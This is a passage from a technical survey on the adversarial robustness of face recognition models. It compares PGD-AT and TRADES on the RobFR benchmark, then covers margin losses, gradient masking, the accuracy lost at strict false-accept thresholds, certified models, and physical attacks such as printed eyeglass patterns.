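Pair and triplet losses can correct movements that barely raise a class-weight loss. In the two-identity example, suppose the embeddings of two photographs of the first person tilt 40 degrees out of the plane in opposite directions. They are then 80 degrees apart, too far to match at a 74-degree threshold. At s = 64 and m = 0.35, the CosFace loss for each photograph is only 0.11, compared with 16.82 for the attack that moves a face to 25 degrees. With a stranger on the second weight vector as the negative, the triplet loss is 0.37, about half the 0.70 for that attack.

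Zhong and Deng's measurements suggest that the difference matters on real faces. They also attacked their CASIA-WebFace baseline through its class scores, trying to make the model predict the same identity for each face as for the target. At a budget of 10 levels, 0.8% of these attacks succeeded, compared with about half of those on embedding distance. The two tests define success differently, but they show that a model can resist almost all attacks through its class scores and still be easy to attack through its embeddings.

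With class weights, every update compares a face with all the training identities, which is an advantage over pairs and triplets. Panum and colleagues' batches contain 112 images from 56 classes, so with CASIA-WebFace each face would be compared with only 55 of the 10,574 other identities, or about 0.5%. Fewer comparisons are a handicap in ordinary training too. Zhong and Deng list LFW accuracies of 98.7% for a triplet model trained on CASIA-WebFace and 99.5% for an ArcFace model.

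The class-weight matrix W grows with the number of identities. For MS1M, W has about 43.6 million weights at 512 dimensions, roughly as many as the whole ArcFace-IR network. Triplet training doesn't need W, but as the number of identities grows, a batch of fixed size contains a smaller share of them and is less likely to include a hard negative. Both approaches still require the attack's repeated gradient computations.

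It is still unclear which approach gives more robust face models. Zhong and Deng's experiment comes closest to a direct comparison because it tests models with and without a triplet term under the same attacks. But both models use ArcFace class weights, and the baseline is neither standard PGD-AT nor TRADES. No published test seems to compare PGD-AT or TRADES with a purely contrastive or triplet-based defence on the same faces under the same attack.

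## PGD-AT and TRADES compared under white-box attack

For the RobFR benchmark, Yang and colleagues trained one face recognition model with PGD-AT and another with TRADES, both on CASIA-WebFace, and ran the same white-box attacks against each. TRADES did slightly better, but its lead is so small that a second training run or a stronger attack could reverse it.

### How RobFR measures robustness

The main results use LFW, with dodging attacks on same-person pairs and impersonation attacks on different-person pairs. Each model keeps the threshold that gives it the best LFW accuracy.

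The benchmark uses four attacks:

- **FGSM** takes a single gradient step that uses the whole budget.
- **BIM** takes 20 smaller steps. It is PGD without a random start.
- **MIM** also takes 20 steps, but each one follows a running total of all the gradients so far.
- **C&W**, the attack by Carlini and Wagner, takes 100 steps and has no fixed budget. For dodging, it minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c max(δ − D(x′, r), 0), where c is a weight. It therefore looks for a small change, and pays a penalty for as long as D is below the threshold δ. Yang and colleagues use it only for l2 changes because it works poorly under the l-infinity norm.

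To find the minimum perturbation with BIM, they raise the budget until the attack succeeds and then narrow the range by binary search. If the attack fails at 8 levels and succeeds at 12, they try 10 next, and the result determines which half to search. Ten rounds shrink a range of 4 levels to about 0.004, so the search can detect very small differences between models. The step size grows with the budget. At a budget of 10 levels, each BIM step is 0.75 levels, so 20 steps can easily reach the limit of the budget.

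The benchmark reports the median minimum perturbation over all pairs, which doesn't show how the weaker half of the pairs behaves. Two models can have the same median even if a budget of 4 levels breaks 5% of the pairs for one and 40% for the other. Yang and colleagues define the minimum perturbation as zero for a pair that the model gets wrong without any attack. If they included such pairs, ordinary recognition errors also lower the median.

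### TRADES leads by a small margin

The table compares the two methods with Softmax-IR, an undefended network trained with the plain softmax loss. The l-infinity medians are in levels out of 255, and the l2 medians use the normalised measure.

| Model | Clean accuracy | BIM, l-infinity, dodging | BIM, l-infinity, impersonation | C&W, l2, dodging | C&W, l2, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
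| Softmax-IR | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| PGD-AT | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 | 2.51 |

Both methods raise the l-infinity medians about sixfold for dodging and sevenfold for impersonation. The medians exceed the training budget of 8 levels, so BIM breaks fewer than half of the pairs at that budget. Accuracy under attack could still be anywhere between about 50% and the clean accuracy of 91%.

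TRADES leads PGD-AT by 0.25 levels (2.4%) for dodging and 0.07 levels (0.7%) for impersonation. Under C&W, its lead is much wider, at 16% for dodging and 17% for impersonation. Neither method trains against l2 changes, and a normalised l2 change of 2.06 is enough to shift 4% of the pixel values by 10.3 levels with the rest unchanged. It's unclear why TRADES is more robust to such changes.

RobFR reports 14 median perturbations for each method, across all attacks and both norms, and TRADES has the larger median in 12 of them. The exceptions are the two single-step l-infinity attacks, which need 12.94 for dodging and 12.38 for impersonation against PGD-AT, compared with 12.69 and 12.12 against TRADES. These two matter less because an attacker with full access would use the iterative attack, which succeeds with a smaller perturbation.

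TRADES leads against both kinds of attack under BIM and C&W. A difference in thresholds cannot explain this, because it would help against only one kind. The 0.3-point difference in clean accuracy is 18 of the 6,000 pairs and could easily be chance.

### Undirected training also protects against impersonation

PGD-AT protects about equally well against dodging and impersonation, although its undirected search might be expected to help mainly against dodging. An impersonation attack on Softmax-IR requires a 15% smaller change to the input than a dodging attack, while for PGD-AT the difference is 1%.

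There are two likely reasons. First, the gradient of the training loss points partly towards the most similar wrong identities, so an untargeted attack often moves a face's embedding towards another person's anyway. Second, if training makes embeddings rotate less under any small change to the input, both kinds of attack become harder.

### Margin losses and input transformations

Yang and colleagues also trained PGD-AT models with four margin losses. One of them, AM-Softmax, has the same formula as CosFace but comes from a different paper. They tested three defences that alter the input image and leave an ordinary model unchanged: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction (using fewer brightness levels), and random resizing and padding.

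| Defence | Clean accuracy | BIM, l-infinity, dodging | BIM, l-infinity, impersonation | C&W, l2, dodging | C&W, l2, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, SphereFace | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 | 1.43 | 1.93 |
| PGD-AT, AM-Softmax | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| PGD-AT, CosFace | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| PGD-AT, ArcFace | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 | 2.35 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
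| Bit-depth reduction | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.02 |

The margins bring no clear benefit. All four models that use them have lower clean accuracy than the standard PGD-AT model, by 2.4 to 6.3 points, and are slightly more vulnerable to dodging attacks. Three are more resistant to impersonation under BIM, though for ArcFace this may only reflect a lower threshold.

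This is disappointing, because tighter clusters should help verification. The reason may be that margins and scales chosen for clean faces are too strict for perturbed ones, as a margin of 0.5 was for TRADES on CIFAR-10. Clean errors may also contribute. If wrong pairs count as zero, 15% of the AM-Softmax model's pairs start at zero, compared with 9% for standard PGD-AT.

SphereFace has the highest impersonation median under BIM, but this probably overstates its robustness. Its single-step impersonation median is 19.56, and switching to BIM cuts that by 35%, compared with 17% for standard PGD-AT. When extra steps help the attacker this much, a better attack may find still smaller perturbations. Under C&W, SphereFace is the weakest of the adversarially trained models.

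The AM-Softmax and CosFace models give a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs, since their losses have the same formula. They differ by 1.2 points in clean accuracy, by 0.05 levels for dodging and by 0.62 for impersonation under BIM. TRADES leads PGD-AT by 0.07 levels for impersonation, which is far smaller than the 0.62 difference between those two models. Its l2 leads of 0.32 and 0.37 seem more reliable, because the AM-Softmax and CosFace models differ by only 0.04 and 0.25 there. This comparison is crude, since the two models may have used different margins or scales.

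Among the input transformations, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction give almost no protection against C&W. Random resizing and padding has an l2 dodging median close to PGD-AT's and loses almost no clean accuracy. However, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude randomised defences from *RobustBench* (2021), a leaderboard for robust image classifiers, because random changes make the gradients noisy and standard attacks much less effective. They also exclude defences with zero gradients, which rounding the pixel values can cause.

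RobFR's figures fit this explanation. MIM needs larger changes than BIM against PGD-AT (10.83 versus 10.34 for dodging) but smaller ones against random resizing (4.25 versus 4.56). Presumably, adding up the gradients averages out some of the noise from the resizing. An attacker who averaged over many random resizings at each step would probably do better.

### Weight decay and early stopping

RobFR compares the training methods on one training set and reports one model for each. Yang and colleagues describe the training attack but do not report the weight decay, stopping rule or any tuning for either method. They report similar overall conclusions on three other test sets, but publish curves for those sets only for the undefended models.

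On image classifiers, training details such as weight decay can matter more than the choice between PGD-AT and TRADES. Weight decay pulls the network's weights slightly towards zero at each update. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* varies it on CIFAR-10 with the same network and a budget of 8 levels, and tests the models with AutoAttack, which combines two PGD variants with automatic step sizes, the FAB attack, and the black-box Square attack.

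| Weight decay | PGD-AT, clean | PGD-AT, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 48.7% | 84.5% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 52.2% | 84.0% | 53.8% |

At equal weight decay, TRADES is about 2 points more robust than PGD-AT and about 2 points less accurate on clean images. But PGD-AT with a weight decay of 0.0005 beats TRADES with 0.0002 on both measures. This mismatch is easy to create by accident, because a widely used PGD-AT implementation and the original TRADES code used those respective values.

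The two implementations also differ in how they treat batch normalisation during the attack. In *Bag of Tricks*, which tested PGD-AT on six networks, running the attack in evaluation mode instead of training mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.3. On faces, a difference like that would be much larger than the 0.3-point gap between the two methods' clean accuracies.

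Early stopping can also change whether PGD-AT or TRADES ranks higher. Adversarially trained classifiers often become less robust on new images if training continues too long. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at the checkpoint that did best under a 10-step attack and at the end of training.

| Checkpoint and test | PGD-AT | TRADES |
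|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint, 10-step PGD | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Best checkpoint, AutoAttack | 46.6% | 40.4% |
| End of training, 10-step PGD | 47.0% | 57.0% |
| End of training, AutoAttack | 38.2% | 38.9% |

Under AutoAttack, PGD-AT is 6 points ahead of TRADES with early stopping and slightly behind without it. The memorisation experiments also included a remedy for this overfitting, which penalises the model when its predictions depart from a running average of its earlier predictions on the same image. With the remedy, both methods reach 51.4% at their best checkpoints, so most of the difference between them was related to overfitting.

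*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) recommends using separate validation images to choose when to stop training, because using the test set for this leaks information. For face recognition, those images should show people who appear in neither the training nor the test set.

Which method does better also depends on the dataset. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), PGD-AT beat TRADES on CIFAR-10 by 77.5% to 71.1% under a PGD attack, but TRADES seems to have done better on traffic signs.

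### When TRADES looks more robust than it is

The SVHN results also show why a 20-step attack may not be enough to rank the two methods. At the best checkpoints, TRADES led PGD-AT by 5 points under 10-step PGD but trailed it by 6 under AutoAttack. Adding PGD steps did not reverse the ranking, since TRADES was still 0.6 points ahead at 1,000 steps.

The likely cause is gradient masking, in which the loss surface becomes so jagged that gradients no longer lead the attacker to perturbations that would work. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with β = 3. Two runs that differed only in their random seeds gave these results:

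| Run | 10-step PGD | Square (black-box) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The masked run looks better under PGD but is only half as robust under AutoAttack. A black-box attack also does much more damage to it than PGD does, which should not happen if the gradients are reliable. With these settings, 7 of 10 runs showed gradient masking. All ten did with β = 1 and none did with β = 6, although halving the batch size at β = 6 led to masking in one run in ten.

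Li and colleagues trace this gradient masking to the TRADES penalty, which training can lower by making the training attack fail instead of making the predictions stable. They found masking more often with lower β, smaller batches, higher learning rates and more classes. CASIA-WebFace has 10,575 classes, which is another reason not to assume that β = 6 suits face recognition.

The white-box results show no sign of gradient masking in RobFR's TRADES model. BIM needs smaller changes than the single-step attack, and C&W needs smaller l2 changes than BIM, as expected when gradients are usable. But masking can make PGD fail even with 1,000 steps, so a black-box attack would be a better check, and RobFR's black-box tests cover only undefended models and commercial services. Running Square or a similar attack on the two released models would be an easy way to test whether the TRADES lead is real.

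### Wrong labels

Researchers often collect face photographs from the web, so some are labelled with the wrong person's name. PGD-AT and TRADES respond very differently to wrong labels, at least in an extreme case. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, by Dong, Xu and colleagues, replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. TRADES still learned to give the assigned label for nearly 100% of the training images, with and without an attack. PGD-AT failed to learn the random labels at all, even when the network, optimiser, number of attack steps or perturbation budget was changed. With correct labels, both methods fitted almost all the training images.

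TRADES can learn the clean images first because its clean loss dominates early training. For roughly the first 25 epochs, only its accuracy on clean images rose. PGD-AT has to fit perturbed images from the start, and its gradients are less stable. A perturbed image lies within ε of the clean one, so its gradient with respect to the model's parameters can differ from the clean gradient by up to εK, where K is the maximum rate at which that gradient changes with the image. The gradients before and after a small parameter update are computed on two perturbed images, which can add up to 2εK to the change in gradient. Adding the clean loss to PGD-AT early in training and then phasing it out allowed it to fit random labels too.

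TRADES uses the identity label only in its clean loss, which could be a disadvantage for face recognition. Its penalty keeps the model's prediction stable under attack, whether or not that prediction is correct. If a stranger's photograph is mislabeled as person A, TRADES may learn to place it near A's weight vector and keep it there under attack. PGD-AT may be less prone to fitting such photographs, but with noisier training.

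No one seems to have tested this on faces, and real face data has far fewer wrong labels than the data in this experiment. RobFR trained models with both methods on the same photographs and didn't vary the share of wrong labels, so its ranking may not hold for a cleaner or noisier dataset.

### Newer tests and other biometrics

Later work on faces has not trained new models to repeat the comparison. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tests a new attack on RobFR's released PGD-AT and TRADES models, so its results cannot show whether newly trained models would rank in the same order. *StyleAT* (September 2026) compares its defence with training on adversarial patches, image filters and a diffusion model that cleans the image, but not with PGD-AT or TRADES.

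For voices, the available results concern PGD training. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) found that PGD training was the best defence tested. It raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 0% to 43%, but did poorly against an l2 attack. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) found that training with a budget of 0.001 protected against attacks up to that size. Larger budgets reduced ordinary performance too much, and training did not converge above 0.01.

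Direct comparisons of PGD-AT and TRADES for voice, iris or fingerprint recognition are hard to find, so the ranking of the two methods for models that compare embeddings seems to be based only on this one face recognition benchmark.

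## What adversarial training costs in recognition accuracy

In RobFR, PGD-AT and TRADES with the plain softmax loss reached about 91% accuracy on LFW, compared with 99.6% for the undefended network. The drop is much larger than these 8 or 9 points for a security system, which has to keep false accepts rare and so can't use the threshold that gives 91%.

### Why 91% hides most of the loss

Half of the 6,000 LFW pairs show the same person, and the rest show two different people. The threshold is chosen to maximize accuracy, which counts false rejections and false acceptances equally. A model with 91% accuracy gets 540 pairs wrong. If these errors split evenly, it accepts 9% of the pairs that show different people. An operator who tolerates one false accept in 1,000 has to cut that rate by a factor of 90. Without retraining, the only way to do this is to make the threshold stricter, which also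 rejects more genuine users.

An undefended model with 99.7% accuracy makes only 18 errors. Even if all of them were false accepts, its FAR would be 0.6%, so a much smaller adjustment is enough.

### The released models at one false accept in 1,000

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* reports results on this stricter test for four of RobFR's released models, each of which combines PGD-AT or TRADES with the ArcFace or CosFace loss. All four use the same 50-layer architecture and were trained on CASIA-WebFace. The fifth model in the table, from *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024), has a mathematical guarantee that limits how far small pixel changes can move its embeddings. The thresholds are cosine similarities, so a higher threshold is stricter.

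| Model | TAR at 0.1% FAR | Threshold at 0.1% FAR | TAR at best accuracy | FAR at best accuracy | Threshold at best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ArcFace | 38.88% | 0.590 | 84.23% | 7.23% | 0.357 |
| PGD-AT, CosFace | 28.47% | 0.484 | 84.03% | 9.67% | 0.260 |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 12.84% | 0.918 | 59.53% | 16.63% | 0.785 |
| TRADES, CosFace | 51.90% | 0.768 | 88.46% | 8.67% | 0.678 |
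| Paik and colleagues | 83.97% | 0.231 | 94.80% | 3.2% | 0.165 |

At a FAR of 0.1%, even the best of the four adversarially trained models rejects almost half of genuine pairs. These figures are somewhat noisy because 0.1% of LFW's 3,000 different-person pairs is only three pairs, so the threshold depends on a few unusually similar strangers.

The better method depends on the loss. With ArcFace, PGD-AT has three times the TAR of TRADES, but with CosFace, TRADES has nearly twice the TAR of PGD-AT. The table doesn't include the plain softmax versions, so their TAR at this setting is unknown.

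The result for TRADES with ArcFace is doubtful. Its best-accuracy figures imply (59.53 + 83.37) / 2 = 71.5%, but *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured 94.92% on LFW for a RobFR-style model with the same method and loss. For the other three combinations, the two sources agree to within 2 points. They may have used different model files or prepared the images differently. If the higher figure is right, TRADES may be ahead with both losses, and its TAR would need remeasuring.

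### A thousand genuine users and a thousand impostors

Suppose 1,000 genuine users and 1,000 impostors each present an unaltered photograph to a system that uses an ArcFace model trained with PGD-AT. At the best-accuracy threshold, the system admits 842 of the genuine users and 72 of the impostors. An impostor who knew nothing about adversarial examples and tried a different account each time could expect to get into one after about 14 attempts.

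At the strict threshold, the system accepts 1 impostor and 389 genuine users, and rejects the other 611 genuine users. Compared with the looser threshold, it stops 71 more impostors but rejects 453 more genuine users, so accuracy over all 2,000 attempts falls from 88.5% to 69.4%.

At the looser threshold, the system trained with TRADES and CosFace admits 885 genuine users and 87 impostors, while Paik and colleagues' model admits 948 genuine users and 32 impostors. At the strict threshold, both admit one impostor, but the TRADES and CosFace system admits 519 genuine users and Paik and colleagues' model admits 840.

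### What the thresholds suggest about spacing

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* reports that ordinary open-source face models typically have thresholds around 0.2. The adversarially trained models have much higher thresholds, possibly because a few pairs of strangers have very similar embeddings or because the models place all faces close together.

The two operating points help to tell these apart. With TRADES and CosFace, 8.67% of stranger pairs have a cosine above 0.678, and 0.1% have one above 0.768. If the cosines follow a bell curve, these two values lie 1.36 and 3.09 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation is then (0.768 − 0.678) / (3.09 − 1.36) = 0.052, and the average is 0.678 − 1.36 × 0.052 = 0.607, which corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. The same calculation gives rough estimates for the other models, and for same-person pairs:

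| Model | Typical angle, same person | Typical angle, strangers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ArcFace | 57° | 81° |
| PGD-AT, CosFace | 66° | 84° |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 36° | 44° |
| TRADES, CosFace | 39° | 53° |
| Paik and colleagues | 70° | 86° |

By this estimate, PGD-AT keeps the embeddings of different people nearly at right angles on average, as an ordinary model does, but the cosines between them vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.14 for the two PGD-AT models and 0.05 for Paik and colleagues' model. TRADES seems to pull the embeddings of all faces closer together, which its penalty can reward.

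Recognition accuracy depends on how much the angles for same-person and different-person pairs overlap, which in turn depends on both the gap between the two averages and the spread around them. Compression alone therefore doesn't ruin recognition. TRADES with CosFace has the highest TAR of the four models, even though its embeddings of different people are only 53 degrees apart.

### Measured robustness moves with the threshold

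*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* also tested an impersonation attack at both thresholds. The attack generates a new face instead of slightly altering a photograph. It takes the target person's embedding, finds the nearest point in a region of embeddings typical of some group, such as men, and reconstructs a face from that point. In the version shown here, the attacker builds the face with another model and never queries the target model. These are the success rates for generated male faces:

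| Model | Success at 0.1% FAR | Success at best accuracy | FAR at best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ArcFace | 0.46% | 9.26% | 7.23% |
| PGD-AT, CosFace | 0.15% | 6.91% | 9.67% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 2.58% | 63.02% | 16.63% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 0.76% | 6.61% | 8.67% |
| Paik and colleagues | 14.96% | 35.31% | 3.2% |

The TRADES model with ArcFace resists 97% of these attacks at the stricter threshold and 37% at the looser one. Part of this drop occurs because the model accepts one stranger in six at the looser threshold even without an attack. At that threshold, both CosFace models accept the generated faces less often than they accept ordinary photographs of strangers. A low attack success rate can also reflect poor recognition, because a model that rejects most genuine users will reject most attackers as well.

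A stricter threshold makes dodging easier. RobFR reports median perturbations of about 10 levels at the thresholds that give the best accuracy. At a FAR of 0.1%, three of the four adversarially trained models reject more than half of the same-person pairs without any attack. If those pairs count as zero, the three models' median perturbation for dodging would be zero. The medians for impersonation would rise. A robustness figure for a face model therefore means little without the TAR and FAR at the same threshold.

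### What the certified model guarantees

Paik and colleagues use a 1-Lipschitz network, so a perturbation moves the unnormalised embedding no further than it moves the image, in l2 distance. Suppose this embedding has length ‖z‖, and the angle between a pair's embeddings differs from the threshold by γ, where γ is below 90 degrees. To change the decision, an attacker has to turn the embedding by at least γ, which means moving it at least ‖z‖ sin γ. No perturbation with a smaller l2 norm can succeed, whatever search the attacker uses.

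The robustness guarantee grows with the embedding's length, but losses based only on angles don't reward longer embeddings. Paik and colleagues found that applying a standard training method to typical face recognition systems gave only very small guarantees, and they propose a different method to increase them.

Their TAR of 83.97% is not evidence that a guarantee reduces accuracy less than PGD-AT does, because they trained on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that is much larger than CASIA-WebFace, and used a different loss and a 22-layer network. The protection also differs. Changing every value in a 112 by 112 colour crop by 8 levels produces a change with an l2 norm of (8/255) × √37,632 = 6.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A typical stranger pair in the table is about 10 degrees from the strict threshold, so the embedding would need a length of about 37 to guarantee protection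 against all such changes.

### Why accuracy falls

The accuracy loss may come partly from too little data, since CASIA-WebFace is a small training set for face recognition. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) states that both theory and experiments support the need for more data and larger networks, though it studies certified image classifiers. However, the size of the training set can't be the whole explanation, because Zhong and Deng fine-tuned an ArcFace model on CASIA-WebFace with perturbed faces and lost only 0.1 points on LFW.

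Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy when the network is too small, because a robust model has to fit the perturbed faces as well as the clean ones. On handwritten digits, Zhong and Deng trained networks of increasing size with their triplet term. Accuracy on both clean and attacked images rose up to a 10-layer network and then levelled off. With a very small network, a larger triplet margin improved robustness but slightly lowered clean accuracy. An 18-layer network did not show this trade-off.

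Yang and colleagues also found that larger networks resisted attacks better, but they compared undefended face models. More recently, *LipNeXt* introduces a design for 1-Lipschitz classifiers that scales to billions of parameters, and reports record clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Part of that gain may come from the design rather than the size. For PGD-AT on faces, nobody seems to have varied the network size while keeping everything else fixed.

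**Closely spaced identities.** Adversarial training has to keep the embedding of every perturbed face away from those of thousands of other people, some of whom look similar. This should become harder as the number of identities grows, but Zhong and Deng's results only partly support that. Fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy by about as much with 85,164 identities as with 10,575, though the model trained on more identities was less robust to impersonation attacks.

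One possible explanation for the accuracy loss is the large perturbation budget. RobFR trained with perturbations of up to 8 levels, although undefended models already fail at 1 or 2. With a budget of 2.55 levels and a weaker training attack, Panum and colleagues' models lost only 1 to 6 points of clean accuracy on non-face images. In speaker recognition, larger budgets also caused larger losses. The budget is the easiest of the four explanations to test on faces because it requires changing only one setting.

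### Ways to lose less accuracy

Fine-tuning an already trained model has the best results on faces so far. Zhong and Deng tested their models on LFW and on YouTube Faces (YTF), a harder set of video clips:

| Training set | Test | Ordinary ArcFace | Fine-tuned on perturbed faces | Fine-tuned with triplet term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | YTF | 95.6% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
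| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| VGGFace2 | YTF | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| MS1M | LFW | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| MS1M | YTF | 97.0% | 96.2% | 96.9% |

Accuracy falls by at most 0.2 points on LFW and 0.9 on YTF. At 99.4% accuracy on LFW, a model misclassifies only 36 pairs, so there can't be much of the overlap that lowers the accuracy of RobFR's models.

The protection is probably weaker too. With the threshold set for a FAR of 0.1%, about half of the impersonation attempts against the fine-tuned CASIA-WebFace model succeeded at a budget of 10 levels. Impersonation against RobFR's PGD-AT model with ArcFace took a median change of 11.42 levels, at a looser threshold that accepts about 7% of strangers. It would take a larger change at a FAR of 0.1%. Zhong and Deng didn't test dodging.

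Fine-tuning sometimes reduces clean accuracy by more than this. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested it on SuperVLAD and BoQ, two embedding models that match photographs of the same place. After three passes through the data, plain adversarial fine-tuning had already lowered clean accuracy, the share of searches whose top result was correct, by 9.5 and 6.9 points. A modified method called ARAFT had lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4 points. The table shows the best accuracy under attack that each method reached within a given loss of clean accuracy.

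| Method and largest clean loss allowed | SuperVLAD | BoQ |
|---|---|---|
| ARAFT, 5 points | 47.3% | 55.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning, 5 points | 0% | 0% |
| Plain fine-tuning, 10 points | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning, no limit | 56.1% | 58.3% |

Plain fine-tuning scores zero because none of its checkpoints stayed within the 5-point limit, which leaves only the undefended model. Without a limit, it ended up slightly more robust than ARAFT, but only after losing 13 to 14 points of clean accuracy. A face recognition experiment could make the same comparison, with TAR at a fixed FAR in place of search accuracy.

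Mixing clean and perturbed faces is another option. Zhong and Deng's triplet method applies the ArcFace loss to clean faces and uses perturbed faces only in the added term. It kept slightly more accuracy than their other fine-tuning method in every row of the table. But TRADES also has a clean loss, and in RobFR it was no more accurate than PGD-AT, so including clean faces in the loss is not enough by itself to preserve accuracy. Starting from a trained model may matter more, though no experiment on faces separates the two effects.

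A defence can also leave the recognition model unchanged. Kilany and Mahfouz describe FaceGuard, a separate module that detects and cleans attacked images before recognition. They report that it preserves accuracy for legitimate users, but warn that such modules can overfit to the attacks used to train them.

### Blur, noise and other natural changes

It would be easier to accept some loss of accuracy if adversarial training also helped with poor photographs. Kang and colleagues tested this by applying 20 kinds of corruption to LFW, including noise, blur, fog and occlusion, at five levels of severity each. They call the improvements from existing defences limited. On average, the adversarially trained models did worse than an undefended network with the same architecture:

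| Condition | Undefended, softmax | PGD-AT, softmax | TRADES, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.53% | 90.85% | 90.65% |
| Average of all corruptions | 91.17% | 78.60% | 80.56% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.77% | 71.37% | 79.05% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 64.73% | 60.96% | 68.31% |
| Defocus blur | 87.65% | 83.41% | 83.90% |
| JPEG compression | 98.96% | 90.54% | 90.19% |
| Low contrast | 89.92% | 61.64% | 66.46% |
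| Fog | 90.43% | 57.67% | 61.22% |

On corrupted images, the seven adversarially trained models, including those with margin losses, had average accuracies between 73.93% and 82.80%. Their lower clean accuracy explains only part of their gap with the undefended network, because they also lost more accuracy when the images were corrupted. The drop was 8.4 points for the undefended network, 10.1 for TRADES and 12.3 for PGD-AT.

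Under some corruptions, the robust models lost less accuracy relative to their own clean accuracy. PGD-AT lost 7 points under defocus blur, while the undefended network lost 12. Both robust models lost less than half a point under JPEG compression. TRADES had the higher absolute accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise.

Fog and low contrast lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 9 to 10 points and that of the two robust models by 24 to 33 points. The training budget may explain the difference. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore differences of a few brightness levels, since an attacker could have added them. The strongest contrast setting multiplies differences by 0.05, so an edge of 100 levels shrinks to 5, below the training budget of 8. The model may therefore ignore detail it needs to recognise the face.

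Training on a natural distortion seems to work better. *ARoFace* (2024) searches for the small face alignment errors that harm the model most and trains on them. On misaligned images, this raised the true accept rate at one false accept in 100,000 by 15.35% on the IJB-B benchmark and 12.75% on IJB-C, compared with ordinary ArcFace training. With AdaFace, a newer margin loss, the gains were 32.9% and 18.03%.

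## Attacks the models were not trained against

PGD-AT and TRADES train a model to withstand changes of a few brightness levels to each pixel value. An attacker may instead wear glasses with a printed pattern, or edit a photograph so that the person smiles or looks older. These changes are far larger than the ones used in training, and robustness to small pixel changes only partly protects against them.

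### Why the protection stops at the budget

The min-max objective depends only on the loss inside S, the set of allowed perturbations, so any robustness outside S is a side effect of training. Two models with the same losses everywhere in S score equally well in training, even if one fails completely just outside it.

The total change to an image is a poor guide to how much harm an attack can do. Suppose an eyeglass frame covers 6.5% of a face image and the attacker can give it any colours. If the original pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, each value in the frame can move by an average of 127.5 levels in the direction the attacker wants. Averaged over the whole image, the change is 0.065 × 127.5 = 8.3 levels per value, almost the same as RobFR's training budget of 8. The glasses would do about as much harm as the training perturbations only if all pixels mattered equally and the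 loss rose linearly with the change. Pixels around the eyes probably matter more than most, and training has only kept the loss low for changes of up to 8 levels per value.

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested PGD training against such glasses, added digitally to photographs of ten celebrities. The undefended model correctly classified 98.9% of the clean photographs. The most robust PGD-trained versions, which were trained with a budget of 8 levels, had an accuracy below 70% on clean photographs and below 40% under strong glasses attacks.

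Wu and colleagues also checked whether the training had failed. They took a model trained on pixel changes that increased in stages to 8 levels and attacked it with changes of that size. It kept 69.4% accuracy, while the undefended model fell to 0%. Yet the models trained in stages resisted the glasses less well than those with ordinary PGD training. The problem was therefore the mismatch between the pixel changes used in training and the glasses.

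### Patches and accessories

The obvious remedy is to keep the min-max objective and change the perturbation set S. Wu and colleagues' Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) trains on rectangles that cover about 10% of the image. The training attack places each rectangle where it does the most harm and can change the pixels inside it by up to half the brightness range. The resulting model was far more robust to the glasses, even though it was trained on a different shape. It also held up against stickers covering 20% of the image.

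In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that this protection does not extend to all accessories. They used DOA to retrain five networks to classify 100 people, then attacked them with glasses, stickers and face masks bearing a coarse colour pattern. Attacks with the masks succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five networks.

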